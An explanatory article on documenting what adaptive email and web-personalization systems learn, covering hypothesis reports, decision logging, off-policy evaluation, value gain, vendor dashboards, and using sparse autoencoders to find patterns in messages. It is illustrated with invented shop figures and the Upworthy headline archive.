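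In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue that Reward Reports, a format whose development Gilbert led, can't track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They propose collecting users' feedback continuously and sorting it by standard measures, such as the seven in HELM, a benchmark that scores language models on accuracy, bias, toxicity and so on. This would keep the report current, but only by adding more outcome metrics.

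There is little evidence that Reward Reports have been taken up since 2023. Hugging Face's free course on reinforcement learning includes them in the unit *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, but Nathan Lambert, one of the format's inventors, wrote that unit. The project's undated website mentions many open questions about where the format applies and advertises for interns to help develop it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives some of the same advice as Reward Reports. It recommends that developers keep dated versions of the rubrics, prompts and thresholds that make up a reward, and track examples that earn an unusually high reward but have weak independent support.

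Keeping the report up to date will probably be difficult. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model's capabilities, training or safety measures. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a similar document for whole AI systems, acknowledges that engineers may feel it slows their work, and suggests generating it automatically whenever they build and release a new version. That would suit a recommender that a company retrains every month, but the shop's bandit changes after every purchase, with no new release to trigger an update. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) also uses automation, but to update the blank template rather than the record of one system.

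A shop should still write down its reward this way, because nobody can judge a learned strategy without knowing what the system was built to increase. The hypothesis report then has to add what the system learned.

### One entry, filled in

Suppose an analyst notices the pattern in the shop's emails and writes that "urgent subject lines work on lapsed customers". This sentence is too vague to act on safely, because "work" could mean more opens or more purchases, and the comparison could be with a plain subject line or with no email. The entry below replaces it and uses the invented results from the shop's 20,000 emails.

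| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Lapsed customers are more likely to buy within 24 hours after "Last chance, ends tonight" than after "Our autumn range", and the system favours the first line for them |
| Customers covered | The 10,000 customers marked as lapsed, half of the list |
| Size | 2 more purchases per 1,000 emails (4 rather than 2); 95% interval from 3.4 fewer to 4.1 more |
| Amount of data | 36 purchases from 9,000 urgent emails, 2 purchases from 1,000 plain ones |
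| Causal or correlational | Causal for these two lines, since the system assigned them at random in fixed proportions |
| Traffic acting on it | 8,000 of 20,000 emails (40%) |
| First seen | 7 September 2026, unchanged since |
| What would overturn it | For the system: its estimate for the plain line becomes the higher one. For customers: in a test with 12,000 emails per line, the urgent line brings no more purchases than the plain one |
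| Owner | The email marketing manager |

The statement names the two lines because the urgent one also mentions a deadline, and the data can't separate the effect of the urgency from that of the deadline. The statement also makes one claim about customers and one about the system, so the entry needs a separate condition for overturning each.

The interval matters more than the estimate. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a range from 1.1 fewer purchases to 5.1 more, but it is unreliable when one group has only two purchases. The table uses Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small counts, and its interval shows that the plain line could easily be the better one. Readers who distrust intervals can see the same uncertainty in the raw counts, because two more purchases after plain emails would have made the rates equal.

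Whether the evidence is causal depends on how the system chose which line to send. Lapsed customers got the urgent line 90% of the time throughout, and chance alone decided who got which line, so the two groups should be alike. If the system had mostly used the plain line during a quiet August and the urgent one during a September sale, the comparison would partly measure the effect of the sale. The entry would then have to say "correlational" until someone adjusted for the probability of sending each line on each date.

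The traffic figure also needs care. The system sent the urgent line to 9,000 lapsed customers, but 1,000 of them would have received it anyway through random exploration. The hypothesis determined the other 8,000 emails, which would change if the preference flipped.

A test is the obvious decision for this entry, since 40% of the shop's emails depend on a difference that may not exist. If the true difference is 2 purchases per 1,000, the urgent line would fail to come out ahead in only about 1 in 400 tests with 12,000 emails per line. The system would normally send the plain line to 2,400 of 24,000 lapsed customers. The test would send it to 9,600 more, which would lose the shop about 19 purchases if the urgent line is better by that amount. The shop could instead wait for results from ordinary emails, but at the current 90 to 10 split it would need about twice as many emails to get an equally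 precise answer.

The last two fields are included because documents of this kind easily end up justifying what they describe. Mehta and colleagues draw this lesson from the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to write since 1970, which often justified projects without holding anyone accountable for their effects. Fixing a condition in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, and naming an owner makes someone responsible for acting on it. How often the owner should review the entry depends on how fast the system changes.

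### What Adobe and Hightouch offer

Some companies that sell adaptive marketing systems already include reports on what the systems have found. The companies' own web pages show what a customer can expect to see, but they are not evidence that the reports improve anyone's decisions.

Hightouch sells AI Decisioning, a system that chooses messages, channels and sending times. Hightouch's *Insights*, last updated in June 2025, describes a dashboard with four views. The views show which groups of customers convert, which versions of a message do well with which groups, how the messages compare overall, and when people respond. Hightouch's clients can also compare results with a holdout group.

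Hightouch promises in its documentation to show why a campaign is working, but its examples contain guesses. In one example, it says that if people in Generation Z convert less often, the tone "may feel too formal", and it recommends trying casual subject lines or emoji. The low conversion rate doesn't support this explanation any more than others, such as price. Hightouch does at least recommend a test as the next step, and its weekly checklist for marketers includes picking one or two ideas to try.

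How the system selects its findings is a bigger concern. Manohar and Argosh (2025), in *Introducing Insights for AI Decisioning*, explain that the system searches thousands of charts and comparisons and displays only the most statistically significant or anomalous results. Among 1,000 comparisons between groups that don't really differ, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and a search for extreme results will show them to the marketer. Their launch post mentions no correction for this.

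Its best-known example comes from WHOOP, a company that makes fitness wearables. Users whose main activity was swimming clicked on martial arts content more often than users whose main activity was martial arts. The statement and the group are clear, but the post gives no click rates, numbers of users or interval. The campaign's goal was also to sell more products, so the system may not have acted on this pattern in clicks. The pattern may be a real fact about swimmers, an accident, or a result of which swimmers the system showed the content to.

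Adobe Target, which personalizes websites, comes closer to reporting on the system itself. Adobe's *Personalization Insights reports* says the reports are meant to explain how its models select content for each visitor. Adobe's original announcement went further, promising access to the algorithm's "thought process".

One of the two reports, Adobe's *Automated Segments report*, divides visitors into groups defined by the models rather than the marketer. It shows the 20 largest groups, each based on one to four attributes, such as visitors in a band of northern latitudes who have viewed fewer than three pages. For each group, it gives the number of visits each offer received and what share of them led to a conversion. This covers several fields of the entry, including the customers, the amount of data and the raw difference in results.

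But the raw difference can mislead, because the system uses each visitor's whole profile, while a group is based on a few attributes. In a group of evening shoppers that mixed regular and lapsed customers, the plain line would look far better, for the same reason it does in the shop's overall figures. The report also leaves out control traffic, which could have given a fairer comparison.

Adobe's *Important Attributes report* describes the other report, which ranks the visitor attributes that most influenced the model. The screen shows the top 10 and a download includes the top 100, with scores that add up to 100%. A score of 30% for the field that marks lapsed customers would show the shop that its system relied heavily on that field, but not which line it favoured for them. The ranking is still enough for operators to spot an attribute they object to and block the models from using it.

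Adobe acknowledges that neither report has confidence intervals and warns that an offer with a lower conversion rate may get more traffic just because the numbers are small. Adobe's tutorial *Use the Personalization Insights Reports* recommends the reports as a source of new hypotheses to test, which is a fairer description than "thought process". Neither company's documentation describes a field for what would overturn a finding or who is responsible for it, so a shop would have to add both fields itself.

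It would also have to keep its own history. Adobe trains these models on the last 45 days of visitors' behaviour. After 90 days, it deletes individual decision records and keeps only the totals for each offer. By Christmas, a shop relying on Adobe's records could no longer check how the system had chosen between two offers in the first week of September.

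## Logging decisions and measuring what each choice adds

The shop's own log needs one record per email, with six fields. The table shows a record for an email to a lapsed customer, and what the shop can't do if it leaves a field out.

| Field | Example | What the shop can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Lapsed | Compare the two lines within one type of customer |
| Options available | Plain, urgent | Distinguish an option the system passed over from one it could not have picked |
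| Option chosen | Plain | Connect purchases with subject lines |
| Logged probability | 0.2 | Estimate fairly how a different policy would have done |
| Reward | 0 (no purchase within 24 hours) | Measure results |
| Model version | 7 September, 09:00 | Reproduce the choice, or separate choices made before and after an update |

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that logs its decisions for the MSN homepage and other sites. The system saves the context, the choice and the probability of that choice at the moment of decision, because a customer database may hold different values an hour later. It adds the reward after a fixed wait, or a default such as 0 if no feedback has arrived by then. Without the fixed wait, an email subject line that makes people buy within minutes would at first look better than one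 that makes just as many buy the same evening.

The system also stores an identifier for the policy that made each decision and makes its random draws repeatable, so engineers can rerun past decisions exactly. Agarwal and colleagues used these reruns to trace a badly performing MSN model to a bug in the learning software, which had reset the range of values the model could predict.

How easily the shop can record the probability depends on how its system explores. With ε-greedy, the shop can calculate it from ε and the number of options. The upper confidence bound method normally involves no chance, so the chosen option has probability 1 and the others 0. The shop would have to mix in some random choices to give the other options a nonzero probability. Thompson sampling, another common method, draws a plausible success rate for each option, given the evidence so far, and picks the option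 with the highest draw. The shop could estimate the probability by repeating the draws a thousand times and counting how often each option has the highest draw, but it must use the model as it stood when it sent the email.

Some companies instead set aside a share of traffic for random decisions. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), Pinterest logs decisions in which every option was equally likely. It then estimates a candidate policy's reward by averaging the rewards in the records where that policy would have made the same choice. Pinterest chose this method partly because it is easy to audit.

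### Estimating what another policy would have earned

The shop can use these records to estimate what it would have sold under a policy it never used. This method, called off-policy evaluation, can estimate sales if every customer had received the plain line, for example. The figures below are again invented and cover a new month with higher purchase rates and more exploration than before.

| Customer | Subject line | Logged probability | Emails | Purchase rate | Purchases |
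|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | Urgent | 0.8 | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| Lapsed | Plain | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Regular | Plain | 0.8 | 4,000 | 6% | 240 |
| Regular | Urgent | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The 10,000 emails sent under the system's policy led to 470 purchases, a rate of 4.7%. The rate for the plain emails alone was 5.2%, but that figure is again inflated because most of them went to regular customers.

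The logged probabilities correct for this. One in five lapsed customers got the plain line, so each of the 20 purchases in that row counts as 5. Four in five regular customers got it, so each of their 240 purchases counts as 1.25. The estimate for always sending the plain line is (20 × 5 + 240 × 1.25)/10,000 = 4.0%, which is worse than the current policy.

The same correction works for any alternative policy. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the system picks option a in context x, π̄(a|x) the probability under the alternative, and f*(x,a) the true average reward. Multiply each reward by the weight π̄(a|x)/π(a|x). For a given context, the average of the result over the system's random choices is

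Σₐ π(a|x) × [π̄(a|x)/π(a|x)] × f*(x,a) = Σₐ π̄(a|x) × f*(x,a).

The system's own probability cancels, which leaves the average reward of the alternative policy. Averaging the weighted rewards over all n records gives the inverse-propensity estimator:

V̂(π̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π̄(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

The cancellation fails if the system never picks an option that the alternative policy would pick. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) therefore assumes that every such option had some chance of being picked. If the shop's system never sent lapsed customers the plain line, nobody could tell from a log of ten million emails how those customers would have responded to it. Agarwal and colleagues met this problem in the recommendation systems that theirs replaced. Those systems did not explore, so they could not evaluate articles they hadn't picked.

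The estimate also applies only to the period the log covers. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and left it unchanged, its click rate was 73% of a freshly trained policy's on the second day and 46% on the third. Subject lines presumably go out of date more slowly than news, but an estimate from September may still be wrong for December.

### Value gain depends on the comparison

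Maher and colleagues build their measure of each component's contribution, value gain, on this kind of estimate. It is the value of the current policy minus the value of the same system without the component:

g = V(π) − V(π̄).

If the shop removes the urgent line, every customer gets the plain one. The urgent line's value gain is therefore 4.7 − 4.0 = 0.7 percentage points, or 70 extra purchases per 10,000 emails.

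The shop can estimate the uncertainty in this difference from each email's contribution to it, which is the email's reward × (1 − its weight). A purchase after an urgent email adds 1, a regular customer's purchase after a plain email subtracts 0.25, and a lapsed customer's purchase after a plain email subtracts 4. These contributions sum to 70, and their spread gives a standard error of about 0.23 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.2 points.

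The 4.7% and the 4.0% come from the same emails, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent estimates. Doing so would give a standard error of 0.36 for their difference and an interval that just includes zero. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) accordingly treats the difference between two policies as the quantity to estimate.

Removing a context field is less straightforward than removing a line. Without the field that marks lapsed customers, the system would have to treat all customers alike, but it could do that in several ways.

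| What everyone gets without the field | Purchase rate | Value gain of the field (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either line, with equal chances | 4.25% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| The urgent line | 4.5% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The plain line | 4.0% | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The field looks clearly useful compared with choosing by coin toss, but it may add nothing compared with always sending the urgent line. Both figures are correct, so a hypothesis report that gives a value gain must also name the comparison policy.

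The best single line is usually the fairest comparison, because a shop that lost the field would presumably send that line to everyone. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) similarly defines the benefit of personalizing as the gain of the best personalized policy over the best single option. In the shop, the best policy sends lapsed customers the urgent line and regular ones the plain line, and earns 5.0%, so personalizing could add 0.5 points. The current policy adds only 0.2 points because its random choices lower the result by 0.3 points. The same formula gives exploration a value gain of −0.3 points, but it leaves out the value of the evidence that exploration produces.

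A weak comparison can make a system look personalized when it isn't. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, simulated customers for whom context made no difference to which of five messages worked. A contextual bandit beat random choice by 11.6% because it had learned to avoid the weaker messages. It had no advantage over always sending the best message. In practice, the best message can be hard to identify. In 31% of their runs, the message that looked best in the training data was not the best in the later data.

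Operators should also be careful about removing several components with low value gains at once. Suppose the shop adds a second urgent line that sells as well as the first, and the system would send either one in the other's place. Removing just one would lose nothing, so each has a value gain of zero. A manager who deleted both for that reason would lose 0.7 points.

Finally, value gain is only as reliable as the reward used to calculate it. Lee and colleagues analysed a test of push notifications at Thumbtack, the online marketplace where they work. The system's same-day reward was higher for users who later converted, but across the five messages, those with higher rewards tended to have fewer later conversions (rank correlation about −0.8). Five messages are too few to establish a pattern, but a message could have had a high value gain in that reward while losing business.

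A shop that also records returns and unsubscribes can use the same log to recalculate value gain for each outcome. Customers randomly assigned to "no email" would also serve as a holdout group.

### When the log is wrong

Small mistakes in the records can badly distort these estimates. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by damaging one part of a day's MSN data, training a policy on that part, and comparing the policy's apparent performance there with its performance on an undamaged part. With correct records, the two estimates agreed within 5%. When the researchers overrode 10% of the choices but kept the original probabilities, the estimates differed by a factor of 3. Including the chosen option in the context that the model learned from caused the largest difference, a factor of 8.7. The size of these differences may be specific to MSN's data, but the researchers had encountered each of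 these mistakes in practice.

An override in the shop would have a similar effect. Suppose the marketing manager dislikes the plain line and, in half of the emails where the system picked it for lapsed customers, replaces it with the urgent one. Only 500 lapsed customers receive the plain line, and 10 of them buy. The true chance of receiving it is now 0.1, but the log still shows 0.2, so each purchase counts as 5 instead of 10. The estimate for always sending the plain line falls from 4.0% to 3.5%. Since 4.8% of customers buy under the altered policy, the urgent line appears to add 1.3 points when it adds 0.8.

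The shop should record both the line the system chose and the line the shop sent. An analyst can then see when the manager overrode the system and, if the manager followed a known rule, correct the probabilities.

### Rarely chosen options

As a bandit learns to avoid an option, that option becomes harder to evaluate. Suppose the shop's system sent lapsed customers the plain line with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2. About 50 of them would get it, and on average one would buy. That purchase would count as 100 purchases and add one percentage point to the estimate for always sending the plain line. The estimate would be 3.0% if none of the 50 bought, 4.0% if one did and 5.0% if two did. At a purchase rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 would buy.

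The direct remedy is to explore more, especially if the shop aims the exploration at the policy it wants to evaluate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 options, in which 1,000 records from a policy that favoured promising options gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that picked uniformly at random. To learn how the plain line performs with lapsed customers, the shop has to send it to more of them and accept some lost sales.

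Another approach, the direct method, relies on the system's reward model. An analyst replaces actual rewards with the model's estimates, f̂, and averages them under the alternative policy. This avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the model biases the result. Lee and colleagues tried it on about 10,000 records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, where they knew the target policy's click rate was 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval ran from 0.438% to 0.474%. The inverse-propensity interval was about 20 times wider but contained the true rate.

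Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start from the model's predictions and use the logged rewards to correct them:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π̄(a|xᵢ) f̂(xᵢ,a) + [π̄(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × [rᵢ − f̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)] }.

The corrections average out to zero if the model is right, and they remove its error on average if the model is wrong but the probabilities are right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if the model is off by 0.5 points and the probabilities by 10%, the bias is at most about 0.05 points.

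Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets with known correct answers. They hid the outcome of every choice except one picked at random, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the inverse-propensity ones.

But a doubly robust estimator would hardly help the shop. Even with a perfect reward model, it would reduce the standard error for always sending the plain line from 0.293 to only 0.291 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from which individual customers happen to buy, and a model of average purchase rates can't predict that. The method helps more when rewards are common and predictable. If the reward were 1 for every customer who stayed subscribed, and 90% of both groups did so after a plain line, the estimator would reduce the standard error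 from 1.4 to 0.5 points.

The standard errors here also assume that the probabilities stayed fixed all month. A real bandit changes them in response to earlier results, and *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) found that standard confidence intervals then contain the true value less often than they should. The paper offers a doubly robust estimator with valid intervals for such data.

Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, give an interval estimate of how much the best policy of a given type would gain over a stated baseline. Their method repeatedly learns a policy from the data so far, tests it on the next observation, and gives less weight to periods when the system explored little. They reanalysed an experiment with job assistance in Jordan and mostly got more cautious estimates than the original researchers,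 but they confirmed that personalizing the assistance helped Syrian refugees. A shop could use such an interval to decide whether to personalize at all. If even the upper end of the interval is below the cost of personalizing, the project isn't worthwhile.

### An interface for operators

Maher and colleagues work for Metica, a London company that uses their interface commercially. They designed it for people who run a bandit but may know no statistics. Their example is a mobile game that chooses which in-app offer to show each player, at prices such as $0.99 or $9.99, to increase spending.

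The first of three panels shows the percentage gain over the original offer, the number of players and the average spending per player. For the shop, with the plain line as the original, the percentage gain would be 17.5% (0.7 divided by 4.0).

The second panel has a row for each offer, showing how much players would be expected to spend if they all saw it, how often the system shows it, and its value gain, which the interface labels "expected benefit". The $0.99 offer has an expected benefit of $0.17, so the game should earn 17 cents more per player with that offer available than without it.

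The third panel covers context with a circular chart that has a segment for each offer and a dot for each combination of player characteristics. Each dot sits in the segment of the offer that the system predicts will do best for those players, and its distance from the centre shows the expected gain over the original offer. A bar chart below shows the value gain of each context field.

An operator could get much of a hypothesis report from these panels, including what the system favours, for whom, and how much money depends on it, but the panels leave out the evidence. The 10th to 90th percentile range in the spending column shows how much predicted spending differs between players, and a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the average.

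Maher and colleagues showed the interface to three marketing professionals in separate 45-minute interviews. All three had long experience with A/B tests but little with contextual bandits. They quickly understood the overall gain and said, based on that figure alone, that they would keep the bandit running. They also identified weak offers and agreed on the best two. They found the circular chart daunting at first, but two of them worked out exactly what a dot's position meant.

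None of them could define "expected benefit", even after extensive prompting. They understood that it compared the offer with something and first guessed the original offer, but ruled this out because the original offer had a non-zero benefit. The shop's baseline, the plain line, likewise has a value gain, because removing it would send everyone the urgent line and lose 0.2 points. A label such as "purchases lost per 10,000 emails if we drop this line" might be clearer, though nobody appears to have tested it.

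All three interviewees asked whether the results were significant, and two wanted to know how many observations each number was based on. Maher and colleagues took this as a lesson for future designs. They also concluded that designers shouldn't avoid technical measures, because the interviewees trusted the figures. This second conclusion is less reassuring, because the interviewees couldn't define a figure they trusted.

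Three interviews can reveal a confusing label, but they can't show how common the confusion is. Even if half of all such professionals could define "expected benefit", three chosen at random would all be unable to define it one time in eight. The study also had no comparison group using an ordinary dashboard and did not measure whether the interface led to better decisions. The people who ran the study had also designed the interface.

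No larger study of operators seems to have followed. *TS-Insight* (Vares, Durant and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard for Thompson sampling that shows each option's estimated success rate, the evidence for it and every past choice. The dashboard can also explain a single choice. In one example, the system picked an option with a lower average estimate because that option's random draw was the highest. But the tool is for developers, does not cover contextual bandits, and had not yet been through a formal user study.

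### Systems with many options

Maher and colleagues expect their table and circular chart to stop working beyond about twenty options, and the estimates also get worse as the number of options grows. Suppose a language model has written 1,000 subject lines and the shop sends each with equal probability. A log of 10,000 emails then contains about 10 with each line, and each of those emails has a weight of 1,000. Doubly robust estimators only partly help. *POTEC* (2024) notes that they still vary greatly when there are many options, because they use the same weights.

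A possible solution is to weight emails by features of the line instead of by the line itself, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) proposes. If half of the 1,000 lines are urgent, the shop can use about 5,000 emails, each with a weight of 2, to evaluate a policy of sending urgent lines. It could use the same estimate for one particular urgent line only if no other feature of a line affects purchases. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call this assumption unrealistic and propose an estimator that needs a weaker one. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) instead applies weights to groups of similar options and uses a reward model for the differences within each group.

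For a hypothesis report, one estimate for urgent lines as a group may be more useful than 1,000 separate value gains. Most of the separate gains would be close to zero, since the system could replace any one line with a similar one. But somebody first has to decide to group the lines by urgency.

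## Finding patterns in what the system sends and what gets a response

A program can find the groups without anyone having to guess them in advance. If a language model has written 1,000 subject lines for the shop, the program can propose patterns in them, such as naming a deadline or mentioning a discount, and check which patterns correlate with purchases or with the system's choices.

The program first needs the texts as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers per text. These numbers are useful for prediction, but each one usually mixes many ideas, so an analyst who found that the 212th number correlates with purchases couldn't tell which idea in the texts was related to them.

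A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the embedding as a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. It then has to rebuild the embedding from those few. If e is the embedding, the network computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂)),  ê = W₂z + b₃,

and training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make ‖e − ê‖² small. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU also sets any remaining negative values to zero. A single headline contains few ideas, so a network that may use only a few features per headline tends to learn features that each correspond to one recognizable idea.

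In this use, the autoencoder processes only the messages, so an operator can apply it to any adaptive system whose messages they can collect, including one rented from a vendor. But the features describe the messages, not the calculations the system used to choose them.

### Four steps from texts to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method built on this idea. One of the paper's datasets pairs headlines that the website Upworthy tested for the same article. The target, or what the method tries to predict, is which headline got more clicks per view. The method has four steps.

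1. *Encode the texts.* Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the headlines' embeddings. One had 256 features with up to 8 active at once, and the other had 32 with up to 4 active, which made 288 features in total. A larger autoencoder draws finer distinctions. It might have separate features for high and low prices where a smaller one has a single feature for prices.
2. *Select features that predict the target.* For each pair, they subtracted one headline's features from the other's and fitted a regression that predicted the winner from the differences. The regression, called a lasso, penalizes large coefficients in a way that sets most of them to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until 20 features remained.
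3. *Name the features.* They showed GPT-4o ten headlines that activated a feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept present only in the first group. They did this three times per feature. A smaller model then used each name to sort 200 sample texts, and they kept the name that best matched the feature.
4. *Test the names.* The smaller model read about 4,400 pairs that had played no part in the earlier steps and marked which headlines fitted each of the 20 names. A second regression checked which names still predicted the winner alongside the other 19. Movva and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, since 20 attempts give chance 20 opportunities.

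The last step uses only the names, so a predictive feature fails that step if its name is bad. In a set of restaurant reviews, one feature got the name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", and that name explained 10% of the variation in star ratings. A vaguer name for the same feature, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem, explained 0.3%.

Movva and colleagues also derived how much predictive power a feature can lose when it becomes a phrase. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with a pattern and texts without it. If Z marks the texts that activate the feature and Ẑ marks those that fit its name, then for outcomes between 0 and 1,

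|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}.

Precision and recall measure how often the name and the feature agree, in each direction. Suppose the name and the feature each apply to 10% of texts, and precision and recall are both 90%. The named pattern's S can then be at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 below the feature's, so if the feature has S = 0.16, the named pattern has S of at least 0.05. If precision and recall are both 80%, the bound rises to 0.22, which is more than 0.16, so the named pattern's S may not be above zero. On a related measure of agreement, the best names for restaurant features had a median score of 0.79, so an analyst shouldn't skip the fourth step.

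### Upworthy's headlines

Upworthy tested every article it published by randomly showing visitors different combinations of headline and image and counting the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of these randomized trials, run from January 2013 to April 2015.

Randomization makes the archive much better evidence than most companies' logs, because the people who saw one headline should resemble those who saw the other. The individual results are still noisy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which reuses part of the archive, reports a median of 3,178 views per version. If 1.5% of viewers click, that makes about 48 clicks. The difference in click rate between two equally good headlines would then have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a fifth of the click rate itself. Movva and colleagues compared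 the headlines with the highest and lowest rates in each test, so some of their winners probably won by chance.

The randomization was also faulty. Matias (2024) explains that an outside researcher noticed tests in which the versions had unexpectedly unequal numbers of views. The problem affected tests between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, which make up 22% of the archive. The likely cause was a cache, a store of ready-made pages run by another company. It seems to have shown everyone one version of a page until that version expired, then fetched the next, so the versions would have reached people at different times. Matias and his colleagues had checked Upworthy's own code before publishing the archive, but the fault was probably outside that code.

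They contacted seven teams that had published causal research using the archive, and no finding changed materially when the teams left out the suspect tests, including the finding that negative words increased clicks and positive words reduced them. Matias cautions that a result from more than 25,000 tests would be hard to overturn by removing a few thousand, and that findings from another archive might change more. Movva and colleagues removed the suspect period before running HypotheSAEs.

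The shop can run the same check on its own log. If the logged probability of the plain line is 0.2, about 1,000 of 5,000 lapsed customers should get it, with a standard deviation of 28. Because the marketing manager replaced half of the plain lines by hand, only 500 customers got it, which is too few to be due to chance.

Movva and colleagues used the remaining headlines to compare HypotheSAEs with three other methods, each of which proposed 20 patterns. AUC measures how well a method's 20 patterns together predict the winners, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

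| Method | How it proposes patterns | Significant patterns | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Names features of a sparse autoencoder | 15 | 0.69 |
| NLParam | Trains a network to predict the target and names its units | 5 | 0.66 |
| HypoGeniC | Shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses | 3 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | Sorts texts into topics and names the topics | 1 | 0.62 |

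Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock won 16 percentage points more often than headlines that didn't. Headlines with direct questions to the reader won 12 points less often, and those about helping a community won 16 points less often. NLParam and HypoGeniC also found that questions reduced clicks, which makes that pattern more credible. But each of the 15 significant patterns is weak alone, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58.

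Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than individual features, so a question headline may also be shorter or vaguer than the one it was tested against, and some pairs may also differ in their image. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* found 417 tests in which only one of two headlines was a question, and treats the comparison as the effect of a question headline as a whole. To learn whether the question form itself loses clicks, an editor would have to write pairs that differ only in that form.

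HypotheSAEs is fast and cheap enough to run every week. On a set of congressional speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost about $70 on a smaller sample. HypotheSAEs saves time and money in its second step, where the regression discards most features before a language model names the rest.

### The target decides what the report describes

The same four steps answer different questions when the analyst changes the target.

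| Target | Texts compared | What a selected pattern describes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks or purchases | Messages that got a response and messages that didn't | The audience |
| The system's choice | Lines the system sent and lines it passed over | The strategy |
| The week | Messages from an early week and a later one | Change |

Most published work looks for patterns in what gets a response. The finding that Upworthy's readers clicked on surprise, for example, describes those readers, and it would hold even if no adaptive system had ever used it. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) has a language model read pairs of headlines, with the more popular one first, and describe the kind of Facebook reader whose clicks made those headlines more popular.

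To describe the shop's system instead, the analyst labels each subject line by whether the system chose it. The log lists the options for every email, so the analyst can pair each chosen line with the ones the system passed over, like Upworthy's paired headlines. If the system writes its own lines instead of choosing from a list, the analyst can compare lines for lapsed customers with lines for regular ones, or the system's lines with those of the original, unadapted model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the tool to compare language models in this way. It found, for example, that Grok-4 asked users for more context or details more often than GPT-5 did, by 45.6 points.

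Now suppose a language model has been writing the shop's subject lines for two months, and the target is the week each email was sent. One of the selected features is labeled "names a deadline". A count shows that subject lines with this feature made up 20% of emails in week 1 and 50% in week 8.

This is a large change in what customers receive, but the system may not have learned anything. Suppose it names a deadline in 10% of emails to regular customers and 60% of emails to lapsed ones, and never changes this policy. If lapsed customers were 20% of recipients in week 1, deadlines appeared in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of emails. If they were 80% of recipients in week 8, the share would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%. The analyst can rule out a change in the mix of customers as the only cause by calculating the share separately for each type. If it rose among both, the policy may have changed,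 the shop may have started a sale with a real deadline, or the language model's supplier may have updated the model. The model version and the list of available options in the log help to distinguish these explanations.

The rise also doesn't show that deadlines increase purchases. To test that, the analyst has to repeat the steps with purchases as the target. If the system uses deadlines more and more but they make no difference to purchases, it is probably acting on a false hypothesis about the customers. If deadlines do increase purchases but the system hardly uses them, it has failed to learn that they work, or its designers never gave it the option.

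Describing the system's strategy takes far less data than describing its audience, because every email shows what the system did but only a few in a thousand lead to a purchase. With 1,000 emails in each week, the 30-point rise has a standard error of about 2 points. Properly testing the difference in purchases between the shop's two original subject lines needed 12,000 emails per line. A small shop could therefore report its system's strategy every week, but it would need months to gather evidence about its customers.

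A small shop may also have too few texts to train a good autoencoder. It could instead use one already trained on a large outside collection of text, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does. The features would be less specific to emails, but the shop would need its own data only to select and test them.

### Confounded patterns

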